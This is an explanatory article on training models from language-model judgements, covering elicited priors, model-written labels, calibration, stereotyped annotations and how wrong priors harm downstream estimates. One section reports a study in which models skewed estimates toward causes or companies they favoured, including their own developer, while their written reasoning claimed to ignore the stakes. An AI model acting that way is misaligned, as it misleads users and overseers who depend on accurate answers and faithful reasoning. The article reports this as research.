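# Language models as a source of supervision: what happens downstream when their judgements are biased or wrong

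## What does it mean to treat a language model as a source of supervision?

In machine learning, supervision is the information a system uses to learn what a good answer looks like. For most of the field's history, it came from people or from measurement. For example, a radiologist marks the tumours on a set of scans, or a survey firm records what respondents earn, and a program adjusts itself until its output matches. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now another source. A researcher who is short of data or labels can ask one for its best guess and fit another model to the reply. The language model is then the supervisor, and any model fitted or trained on its output is the downstream model, which may be anything from a regression with eight coefficients to another language model.

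### What pretraining leaves in a model

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of its training. Software feeds it very large amounts of text, hides what comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the true continuation gets a higher probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, called a base model, as an approximation to the distribution of the text. Nobody enters facts one by one, but the model can hardly give a high probability to the right continuation of "the capital of Kenya is" or "flats near the station cost" unless its numbers encode something about Kenya and about flats. Talk of a model's beliefs is shorthand for its answers and the probabilities attached to them.

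Those beliefs come from text that stops at a training cutoff, and *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) notes that knowledge is already thinner for the period just before it. Even a model that has learned the newer fact may answer with the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) asked four small open base models who held various offices, using 8,746 changes of office-holder. In 53% to 54% of cases, the models gave the former holder a higher probability than the successor. Much of this was because the models didn't know the newer fact. But in 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could produce the successor's name, it did so only when the question included a date, and otherwise named the former holder. The wording of a request can therefore determine which of two stored answers is used as supervision.

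Other errors come from the training text. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper on chatbots in museums, describes the best-known demonstration, in which Lin and colleagues asked models questions such as what happens when someone breaks a mirror. People often write that this brings seven years of bad luck, but rarely that the mirror will be in pieces. The best model answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Those were early models. Developers now follow pretraining with post-training, which trains the model further towards answers that people prefer, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training may do less to reduce errors that few texts refute. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) found that three chatbots did better than a Spanish sample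 on the myth that screens cause autism and worse on the myth that autistic people have no empathy. This is weak evidence at most, because the study scored people and models on different scales.

Clean text would not solve the problem either. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

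Who wrote the training text matters too. Models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse on those of Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). The evidence on values is less clear. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put survey questions to twelve models and placed the answers on a standard map of national values. All ten models they could place, including several Chinese ones, landed in the self-expression half of the map, which they read as a Western lean. Yet changing the tone of the prompt could move a model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between countries, and on 42% of the model-question pairs the noise was larger than the differences between models. The lean looks real, but its cause is unsettled. An earlier study attributed it to the mix of training text, while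 Nguyen and Ahmad think the survey method accounts for at least as much of where a given model lands.

### Four ways into another model

An estate agent wants to know how much an extra bedroom adds to the price of a house, but has records of only twenty sales. The agent can ask a language model for a best guess and a margin of uncertainty, then update that estimate using the sales. Statisticians call the starting estimate a prior, and a prior obtained by asking a language model is an elicited prior. Zou and Liu (2026) did this in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* on several datasets, including New York housing data from after the model's training cutoff. Their prompt asks for a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for every feature. When they removed the feature names, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same noncommittal prior, centred on zero, on every try, so whatever the model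 had contributed came from the meaning of the names.

Language models most commonly provide supervision by writing labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" on an email, and a model can label a whole mailbox in an afternoon. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label about 26,000 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, then trained small classifiers on those labels. A classifier trained this way runs without the language model, so its users may never learn that its standard for hostility came from one.

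Developers use preferences and rewards when a task has no single right answer. For example, a shop might want an assistant that replies politely to complaints. A language model acting as judge compares two draft replies and picks one. The developers use thousands of these picks to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, and then train the assistant to raise that score. This is called learning from AI feedback. The judge can also supply the reward directly. In *LMPriors*, Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to reward a simulated robot for keeping away from water.

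The supervisor and the downstream model can also be the same model. For example, a developer might give a model the same school arithmetic problem twenty times, find that fourteen of the answers agree, and train the model on that answer as if it were correct, though nobody has checked it.

### How a belief can be wrong

Take the estate agent again. Suppose the elicited prior puts the value of a bedroom at 30 thousand, give or take 10 (its standard deviation), while the twenty sales alone suggest 50 thousand, also give or take 10. The posterior is what the agent should think after combining the two. In the simplest case, where both uncertainties follow the bell curve, it is an average in which each side counts in proportion to one over its squared uncertainty:

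posterior mean = (30/10² + 50/10²) / (1/10² + 1/10²) = 40

If the model's stated uncertainty had been 5 instead of 10, the same calculation would give 34. The guess would be no better, but it would count for four times as much as the sales.

Errors in labels can be systematic or random, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates the two with a worked example. A model and an expert score the same ten student study goals for how specific they are, from 0 to 2. Seven of the model's scores are one point too high and none is too low, so its average is 1.7 where the expert's is 1.0. This error is systematic because it recurs for a recognisable kind of input, and scoring ten thousand more goals would leave the average just as far off. Random error has no consistent direction. If a coin toss decided whether each score was one point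 too high or one too low, the average would typically be off by about 0.1 over a hundred goals and by 0.01 over ten thousand. Random error still blurs real relationships and makes them harder to detect. Systematic error does not have to come from pretraining. In the guide's example, at least part of it came from a loose definition in the prompt, because the model was also giving credit for goals that were measurable.

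A stereotype, in the statistical sense, is a systematic error or exaggeration tied to a social group. (Social scientists often also require, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) does, that the association reinforce existing hierarchies.) Some stereotypes are simple mislabelling. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote the same messages in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English and asked 19 models whether the tone was professional. Every model rated the second version professional less often, by an average of 77 percentage points. Other stereotypes exaggerate a real pattern. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of it in the answers of model-simulated respondents. In *Generating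 the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied 1.5 million model-written profiles of American workers and found that the models tended to give each occupation a single dominant gender, so that a trade that is, say, 80% male comes out almost entirely male. But the distortions do not all favour the majority, since White workers' share of the profiles was 31 points below their share in the official statistics.

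Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches how often a prediction or answer is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days with a 70% forecast. A model that attaches 90% confidence to a hundred answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 points. Coverage applies the same idea to ranges. About eighteen of twenty 90% intervals should contain the true value, and if only eight do, coverage is 40%. Zou and Liu found that coverage for elicited priors ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the case.

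A supervisor can be wrong on average, wrong about particular groups, or overconfident, and it can have any one of these faults without the others. Imagine a model that grades essays from two schools of equal size. If it adds 0.7 points to every essay, the average is wrong, but the ranking of pupils and the gap between the schools don't change, and subtracting 0.7 corrects the grades. If it adds a point for one school and takes a point from the other, the average is right but the gap is wrong by two points, and an accuracy check that pools the schools might miss the error. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses the word "bias" only for this second kind of error, which depends on who the subject is. In the study, three models, all now old, analysed interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about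 hopes for their children. The models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics, enough to change the effects that a researcher would have estimated.

A language model's overconfidence does harm when a later step uses its stated uncertainty to decide how much weight to give its guess. Riegler and Hellton (2025) found in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* that chatbots could get the direction of an association right and still propose priors so narrow that they agreed poorly with the data.

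### Why people accept the risk

People use language models to label training data mostly because human labels are expensive. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2's labels on all 26,000 comments, or about a tenth of a cent per label, and $316 for 3,800 labels from crowdworkers, or about eight cents each. When tested against a separate set of human answers, the classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels beat those trained on the crowdworkers' labels, provided the prompt split the task into the same two questions that the crowdworkers had answered. Using a model also spares people from reading abuse all day, and it can help in languages for which qualified annotators are hard to find.

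Human labels are not a gold standard. The crowdworkers in that study agreed with one another only moderately. They disagreed mostly about whether a comment was negative about immigrants or only about immigration policy.

Language models can supply priors when data is scarce. A hospital with thirty patients who have a rare disease cannot recruit three thousand more, so a rough guess from a model may be better than starting from nothing.

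Human labellers also cannot judge some kinds of work well, however much they are paid. Most people can say which of two apologies sounds more sincere, but far fewer can tell which of two long programs hides a security flaw, or whether a forty-page proof holds, and none of them can do it for the hundreds of thousands of examples that training may require. The range of such tasks grows as the model in training becomes more capable. A supervisor is hardest to check on these tasks, because the people who would check its judgements could not judge the work well themselves.

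### What decides the harm

How much damage a wrong belief does downstream depends on two conditions: whether the error is systematic, and whether later evidence can override it.

More labels reduce the effect of random error, but neither more labels nor repeated queries to the same model reduce systematic error. Zou and Liu drew twenty priors from one model and found that their average was no more accurate than a single draw, because the draws shared nearly all of their error.

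Whether real data can override a model's wrong judgement depends on how the judgement is used. A prior is designed to be combined with data, so enough data can correct it. With 500 sales instead of twenty, the agent's own estimate would have an uncertainty of about 2 thousand, and the posterior would move from 40 thousand to about 49 thousand, close to what the sales show. Overconfidence can prevent this correction. If the model had given its guess of 30 thousand an uncertainty of 1 thousand, the same 500 sales would bring the posterior only to 34 thousand. For that reason, one of Zou and Liu's methods ignores the model's stated uncertainty and uses the data to set the width of the prior. This cut the harm from a wrong guess to a quarter of what it was under a standard fixed width.

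When a language model has labelled every comment in the training set, the classifier has nothing else to learn from, so it can't distinguish a bias in the labels from a real pattern in the comments. Errors in a reward are even harder to correct from within, because training pushes the downstream model towards whatever scores well, including mistakes. A model that trains on its own answers gets no outside evidence unless somebody supplies it, for instance by running the code or looking up the answer.

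## How accurate and how well calibrated are the beliefs that models report?

Anyone who plans to train on a model's beliefs can first test them on questions with known answers. Suitable questions are hard to find, because the model may have read the answers during pretraining. If it has, a correct reply shows only that it remembers the answer. The estate agent needs to know how well the model guesses figures that haven't been published.

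### Guessing real statistics

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, avoided this problem by computing statistics that probably nobody had published. They took an American health survey, Glassdoor job listings and PitchBook's records of company funding, and filtered each by up to three randomly chosen conditions, which gave them 178 questions. A typical question is what the average weight is of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. A model that has learned how weight varies with diabetes should be able to estimate this closely without having seen the figure.

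The model has to answer with a probability distribution. It chooses a shape, such as a bell curve for wages or a lopsided curve for company valuations, and gives its centre and width. The prompt explains that the width should express doubt about the average, not how much individual people differ.

An error of four kilograms is hard to judge on its own, so Renda and colleagues compared each guess with an estimate based on a few real records (people, jobs or companies) drawn at random from the group in question. They also checked whether combining the guess with the records gave a better estimate than the records alone. The table shows how often each comparison favoured o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was among the better performers.

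| Data | Guess beats 5 records | Guess beats 30 records | Guess plus 5 records beats the 5 alone | Guess plus 30 records beats the 30 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74% | 38% | 70% | 50% |
| Job listings | 37% | 9% | 71% | 71% |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% | 70% | 82% |

Overall, a model's guess was about as informative as five records, but the estate agent gave it the same weight as twenty sales. With the weight of only five sales, the posterior would have been 46 thousand instead of 40 thousand.

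A model's guess that is less accurate than an estimate from five job listings can still improve that estimate when combined with the listings, because its errors are unrelated to which listings the researcher happened to draw. But the percentages count every win, however small. Measured by average error, most of the models did no better than five records, and some did far worse. Renda and colleagues dropped the smallest of their six models from the main comparison because it misread units, which made its answers wrong by orders of magnitude.

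Calibration varied with the subject. The best models were overconfident about company funding: it took a range of more than two standard deviations either side of their guess to include 80% of the true values, compared with about 1.3 for a well-calibrated bell curve. On job listings they were, if anything, underconfident. All the models tended to guess too high. A model's stated uncertainty was a fair guide to which of its guesses were worst on the health survey, but not reliably so for jobs or funding. Changing the system prompt, the amount of reasoning or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

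### Intervals that are too narrow

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found that newer models were severely overconfident. They put 400 questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked for a best guess and a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

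The wording of the questions may explain some of this. One of their sample questions asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In survey reports, that phrase usually refers to sampling error, which is small when the survey is large. A model that interpreted it that way would give a narrow interval however uncertain its estimate was.

Models are also overconfident on questions that don't involve surveys. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models on estimation puzzles from school science competitions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, so a model only has to find the right order of magnitude. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's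 intervals covered 63% of answers when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% when it asked for 95%, and 64% when it asked for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons from only the middle of the range of answers it considers possible, ignoring both extremes. If that middle part holds 65% of the probability, an interval drawn inside it can't cover much more than 65%. This fits the flat results, but they assumed it and did not test it directly. They also estimated GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to each possible answer, instead of asking it for an interval. Coverage rose to between 85% and 90%, still well short of 99%. The probabilities therefore reflected considerably more uncertainty than the model's written intervals did.

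In Hobor and colleagues' study, the choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% of the true value, and its intervals covered 43% of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, had a median error of about 90%, and its intervals covered just under 10% of the answers.

More reasoning had no consistent effect. It made the intervals wider on average, but coverage did not improve significantly. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% to 39% between the low and medium reasoning settings, then barely changed at higher ones. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best at its lowest setting, but at that setting it gave no usable answer to more than a fifth of the questions, and those it did answer were easier. Web search did not reliably help either. In a small trial, it raised Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit,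 and its improvement could have been due to chance.

The models' errors on health questions also tended in one direction, towards underestimates. Their median estimate for the prevalence of a condition or habit was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Renda and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, towards overestimates, on questions from the same survey. A uniform correction, such as adding twenty points to every health estimate, would therefore improve some estimates and make others worse.

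All these coverage figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. More capable models generally did better, so current ones may be better calibrated, but that needs measuring. One new way to measure calibration is *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which generates short memos from a process with preset probabilities. An evaluator can therefore check each reported probability against the true one, whereas checking calibration on real events requires pooling many forecasts. The memos follow fixed templates, so a model could do well on them and still be badly calibrated on ordinary prose.

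### Widening the intervals

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for stretching intervals until they cover the truth as often as they should. It needs no access to the model's workings, only a record of how far the model has missed on questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues' version goes like this:

1. Collect questions with known answers, similar to the ones of interest, and ask the model for a best guess and an interval on each.
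2. For each question, divide the distance between the guess and the true answer by the width of the interval. A score of 2 means that the truth was two full widths away from the guess.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick one by its rank. The rank is the number of questions plus one, times the desired coverage, rounded up. With nineteen questions and a target of 90%, that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so take the eighteenth score.
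4. For each new question, replace the model's interval with one that extends that many widths on either side of its guess.

This works because, if the new question comes from the same pool as the other nineteen, its score is equally likely to take any of the twenty places when all the scores are ranked. So however good or bad the model is, the new score has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest eighteen, and whenever it is, the stretched interval contains the truth.

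If the model is bad, though, the intervals become very wide. Suppose it gives the estate agent a range of 20 to 40 thousand for the value a bedroom adds, with a best guess of 30 thousand, and the eighteenth score is 1.5. The stretched interval runs from zero to 60 thousand. This interval doesn't overstate the model's accuracy, but the agent probably already knew that the value was somewhere in that range.

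Both studies corrected coverage this way. Epstein and colleagues calibrated on 500 questions, widened every interval by the same fixed amount, and got almost exactly the coverage they wanted at every confidence level. They also used a score that penalises both width and misses, so that a model can't score well just by giving very wide ranges. Widening the intervals improved this score by 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals.

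Hobor and colleagues brought most of their intervals close to 95% coverage, using multipliers that were typically between 2 and 5. Their formula extends the new interval by that many original widths on each side, so the full range becomes four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as they describe.

They also calibrated on at most thirty questions for each combination of model, reasoning setting and dataset. With thirty questions and a target of 95%, the rule selects the thirtieth score, so the worst miss alone sets the width of every interval. They recommend at least fifteen questions, but with fewer than nineteen the rule requires a rank higher than the number of scores, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

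The method needs cases with known answers, which are often scarce where elicited priors are most attractive. The hospital with thirty rare-disease patients is unlikely to have nineteen similar diseases with known answers. It could calibrate on common diseases, but the model has read far more about those, so its errors on them would probably be smaller, and intervals widened to fit those errors would still be too narrow for the rare disease. Even with a suitable set of diseases, the guarantee holds only on average, so 95% coverage overall could mean 99% on familiar topics and 70% on obscure ones.

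Widening an interval also doesn't change the guess. If the model puts a common condition at 18% when the true figure is 40%, a wider interval may include the true figure, but anyone who uses the guess as a label or a prediction gets the same error as before.

### Estimates that follow the stakes

Some errors appear only when something depends on the answer, so a test on neutral questions would miss them. In *VALUE LEAKAGE*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts swapped the causes. In every case the user asked for the most accurate estimate possible.

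The threshold was the model's own median answer when nobody mentioned a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side about half the time. Betley and colleagues defined bias as

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

which is 0 if the bet has no effect and 1 if every estimate favours the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their estimates fell on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. With the threshold at the median, a small nudge can be enough to change sides, so these numbers show how often the bet mattered and not how far it moved the estimate. But the results were similar when the threshold was well above or below the median, where a model usually has to move further.

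The reasoning that models write before they answer would not always have warned a user of the bias. In one case, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. It began at 54 million and kept revising its assumptions, passing through 48 and 41 million before settling on 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet. Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the good side. Developers who check a supervisor's labels by reading its explanations would catch the bias in the Qwen models, but might be reassured by Claude's explanation.

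A bet about giraffes is artificial, and some models described it as an attempt to manipulate them. So Betley and colleagues also asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and had the user mention a possible investment in one of several AI companies. Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. This does not show that GPT models are more honest in general, because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, and a model with no preference between the outcomes would show no bias even if its preferences easily affected its answers.

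In the experiment closest to supervision, coding agents graded written responses that all came from the same language model but were labelled as coming from different ones. Every agent gave higher scores to responses attributed to more capable models. Telling the agents to be fair removed this bias in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not in OpenAI's Codex.

Conformal prediction is little use here if the known answers used to calibrate it come from neutral questions, because the model behaves differently when there are stakes. Betley and colleagues found the bias by asking the same question twice and changing only which answer the model had reason to favour. This method doesn't require knowing the true number of spots.

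### Judgements with no answer key

A giraffe has a definite number of spots, even if nobody has counted them. Developers also want models to judge questions for which no such fact is available, such as which of two research plans is better, where the closest thing to a right answer is expert opinion and experts disagree.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised preferences that they held with strong confidence.

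For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had rated at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer on 77% of these pairs.

The best of nineteen models, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs. The others scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is at the edge of what luck could produce, and with nineteen models it would not be surprising for one to score this high by luck. Fable 5's score did rise with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that its result was not just luck. More reasoning also raised its score by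 a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both formats.

Some of the models' mistakes followed a pattern. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, even though they were told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Averaging over both orders can cancel much of the order effect, but it doesn't reduce the bias toward proposals that closely answer the question, because the model sees the same question in either order.

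A score on this test measures agreement with the researchers, who could be wrong. Before the discussion, they had 90 minutes to assess fifteen proposals, or about six minutes each. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This is a fair objection to treating the 77% as a ceiling on human judgement. But developers who use a model as a judge usually collect quick comparisons like these, so the low scores are relevant to that practice.

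Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave twenty models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, using experimental computing about 2.3 times as efficiently (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The results allow a model to drop ideas that fail, but a judge that only reads two proposals gets no such feedback.

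## What does a wrong prior do to a model that also learns from data?

A regression with an elicited prior is also fitted to observations. How far they can correct a wrong guess depends on what the researcher uses the guess to decide and how much confidence is attached to it.

### Turning names into assumptions

Most learning algorithms work on a table of numbers and ignore the column headings. An algorithm that predicts commuting time treats "favourite colour" the same way as "distance to work", and with few rows it may find a chance pattern in either. Choi and colleagues proposed an early general method for using the headings. They gave GPT-3 each variable's name and description, then used its answers to alter the algorithm that would learn from the numbers. They tried this for choosing variables, finding the direction of cause and effect, and setting rewards.

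To choose variables, they asked GPT-3 whether each one mattered for the prediction and computed a score:

score = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

They kept the variables that scored above a threshold and deleted the rest. One task was to predict from census data on Californian households whether a person's commute took more than twenty minutes. For this task, they kept 59 of 281 variables. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was 83% accurate with those 59 and 74% accurate with all 281. Three other kinds of classifier each gained about one percentage point from using the smaller set.

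The cause-and-effect task was to decide which of two variables influences the other, such as the amount of fine aggregate in concrete and the concrete's strength. A statistical method that used only the numerical data was right on 58.7% of the pairs. GPT-3, which was given only the variables' names and descriptions, was right on 83.5%. Adding the log odds from the two gave 84.5%.

If a variable is deleted because GPT-3 wrongly rejected it, more data can't correct the error, because the classifier never sees that column. Wrongly keeping a variable does less damage, since a classifier with enough data can learn to ignore it. GPT-3 wrongly kept variables when Choi and colleagues mixed columns from a census income dataset into a breast cancer dataset. It marked age and gender as relevant to cancer, which was reasonable given their names, but those columns described different people from the ones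 in the cancer data.

Adding the model's log odds to those from the data is a soft use of the model, because strong data can outweigh it. Suppose the model gives "A causes B" a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, while the data favour "B causes A" by 9 to 1. Adding log odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the combined odds are 4 to 9, and the probability that A causes B falls to 31%. If the model had given 99%, the same data would have lowered it only to 92%. A soft rule therefore protects against a wrong prior only if the model isn't overconfident.

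GPT-3 rated how good it was for a robot that isn't waterproof to be at various distances from water, and the ratings became reward bonuses, from −1 in the water to 0.95 at three squares away. The robot entered the water 2,917 times during training, compared with 8,278 times without the bonuses, and it still learned the best route. If GPT-3 had rated water highly, the bonuses would have drawn the robot into it. Choi and colleagues point to a known safeguard, potential-based shaping, which bases each bonus on the change in rating as the robot moves from one square to the next. The bonuses then add up to zero over any loop that returns to its starting square, and the best route stays the same whatever ratings the model gives.

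### Treating each answer as one vote

Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, developed a method that keeps a language model's causal judgements open to revision for longer. It is for data that arrives in batches, such as a website's weekly statistics, where any one week may be untypical. The judgements need revision because language models propose too many causes. On a textbook network of eight variables about lung disease, GPT-4o found every true link, but between 52% and 77% of the links it proposed were false, depending on the settings.

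For each batch, the method works like this:

1. A standard algorithm draws a causal graph from the new data, taking as given any links that the method has already accepted.
2. The language model answers questions about the links where another answer should be most informative, up to a fixed number of questions. Besides "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no link", it can choose a hidden common cause or leave the direction open.
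3. Each answer adds one vote to a running count for that link.
4. The method accepts a link once one option has enough votes. It requires more votes when the earlier ones were split.

On the lung disease network, the final graph scored 0.67 on a scale that combines the share of true links found with the share of proposed links that are true. The best earlier method that also used a language model scored 0.40, and the best that used data alone scored 0.29. Those results used GPT-3.5, an old model, but the approach also beat competing methods with three newer small models. Its advantage shrank on the largest network, which had 37 variables, and using data alone produced fewer wrong links there.

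Repeated votes from one model are weaker evidence than they look. On one of two web analytics datasets, the model's answers were unanimous by the sixth batch, but the final graph scored only 0.20. The reference graph was an algorithm's estimate, so errors in it may explain part of the low score. Accepted links also constrain every later graph, so the model's votes act as a soft constraint until a link crosses the threshold and a much harder one afterwards.

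Verma and colleagues also tested a badly wrong prior for a quantity. In data on red wine, they left out the alcohol content, which averages about 11%, and started from a prior centred on 50%. Their estimates of how alcohol affects the other variables improved more slowly than with GPT-3.5's guess of 12.5%, but kept approaching the right values as more batches came in.

### When a prior does more harm than good

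The speed of that recovery follows from a short calculation for a single regression coefficient. Call the noise variance of one observation s² and the number of observations n. Without a prior, the expected squared error of the estimate is s²/n. Now add a language model's guess that is off by d, with a stated variance of t². The posterior mean is a weighted average of the guess and the data's estimate, and the weight on the guess is

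w = s² / (s² + n·t²)

The guess contributes an error of w·d, and the data contribute (1 − w) times their own random error. Because the random error averages zero, the two parts simply add once squared:

expected squared error = w²·d² + (1 − w)²·s²/n = (s⁴·d² + n·s²·t⁴) / (s² + n·t²)²

The prior helps if this is no larger than s²/n. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves a simple condition:

n·(d² − 2t²) ≤ s²

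The table shows what happens as the stated uncertainty changes and the guess stays off by 0.5, with s² = 1 and twenty observations.

| Stated uncertainty (t) | Weight on the guess | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.042 |
| 1.0 | 5% | 0.046 |
| No prior | 0% | 0.050 |

The same wrong guess makes the estimate worse when the model's stated uncertainty is about 0.2, and better when it is 0.5. The harm therefore comes from overconfidence. The best stated uncertainty equals the size of the actual error, here 0.5. Overstating the uncertainty wastes some of the information in the guess, but the result is never worse than having no prior.

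By the same condition, a prior helps at every sample size if its guess is off by no more than about 1.4 times its stated uncertainty. If the guess is off by more, the prior helps only while data is very scarce. In the example with t = 0.2, the prior helps with up to five observations and hurts with six or more. The harm then fades, and by 500 observations the squared error is 0.0024 with the prior and 0.0020 without it. In the estate agent's case, if an extra bedroom is worth 50 thousand, the prior of 30 thousand, give or take 10, is off by twice its stated uncertainty. It improves the estimate with fewer than ten sales and worsens it with more than ten.

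Deleting a variable is the extreme case, equivalent to a guess of zero with zero uncertainty (t = 0). The formula then gives a squared error of d² regardless of the number of observations.

All this assumes that the features are unrelated and that each coefficient has its own guess and error. The same prior can therefore improve some coefficient estimates in a regression and worsen others.

A researcher can't safely let the language model choose the width of a prior either. Riegler and Hellton asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a narrower and a wider set of priors about heart disease, and for their confidence in each. All three assigned 60% to 65% of their confidence to the narrower set. Claude's and Gemini's narrower sets agreed less well with the data than their wider ones. ChatGPT's narrower set agreed better, but only because its wider set contained almost no information.

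### Elicited priors against ordinary ones

An elicited prior has to beat the zero-centred priors that statisticians already use when they have little data, not just the absence of a prior. These ordinary priors pull every coefficient towards "no effect", which dampens chance patterns. Some have a fixed width and others take their width from the data. Zou and Liu compared elicited priors with the best of these ordinary priors on six problems. They drew small training sets at random, mostly a hundred for each problem and sample size, and measured how well each regression predicted the remaining cases.

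Two problems use Californian house prices, one with the real prices and one with coefficients that the researchers fixed in advance. Others concern diabetes progression, breast cancer diagnosis, and New York house sales. The last problem is a stress test with random true coefficients, so knowledge of the world cannot help. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the priors in the table below, except for New York, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, supplied them. The table shows changes in prediction error with twenty training examples, and negative numbers mean that the elicited prior reduced the error.

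| Problem | With the model's stated widths | With one width set by the data |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −11.5% | not reported |
| New York sales | −5.8% | −5.1% |
| California, fixed coefficients | −3.2% | −0.8% |
| Diabetes | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| Random coefficients | +15.1% | +3.7% |
| California, real prices | +25.1% | +25.8% |

Several of these results are less clear than they look. The gain on diabetes could be due to chance. A few extreme houses in the test data caused the large loss on real Californian prices, and without them the elicited prior was the most accurate, by about 3%. On breast cancer, the outcome depended on which model gave the prior, and Gemini's raised the error by 16%. The gains also disappear quickly as data accumulates. In New York, the 5.8% gain fell to 2.2% with fifty sales and to nothing with a hundred.

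Six problems are too few to show how often elicited priors help, and researchers could have picked them because they suit the method. Zou and Liu therefore wrote down a selection rule before retrieving any more data, and used it to choose 18 other distinct problems. Gemini supplied all the priors. With twenty training examples, the priors clearly improved predictions on six of these problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. The six included predicting the strength of concrete, the energy efficiency of buildings and the demand for shared bicycles. On eight problems the difference was small, from a 1.2% improvement to a 3.7% loss. On the other four, the priors made predictions worse by 8.8% to 57%.

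The losses were much larger than the gains. Averaged over the 18 problems, the elicited prior raised the error by about 5%, or by just under 2% without the worst case. That case was a simulated dataset about pollen whose column names don't describe how the numbers were generated. The four also included another simulated dataset and an air quality dataset in which two features almost determine the answer.

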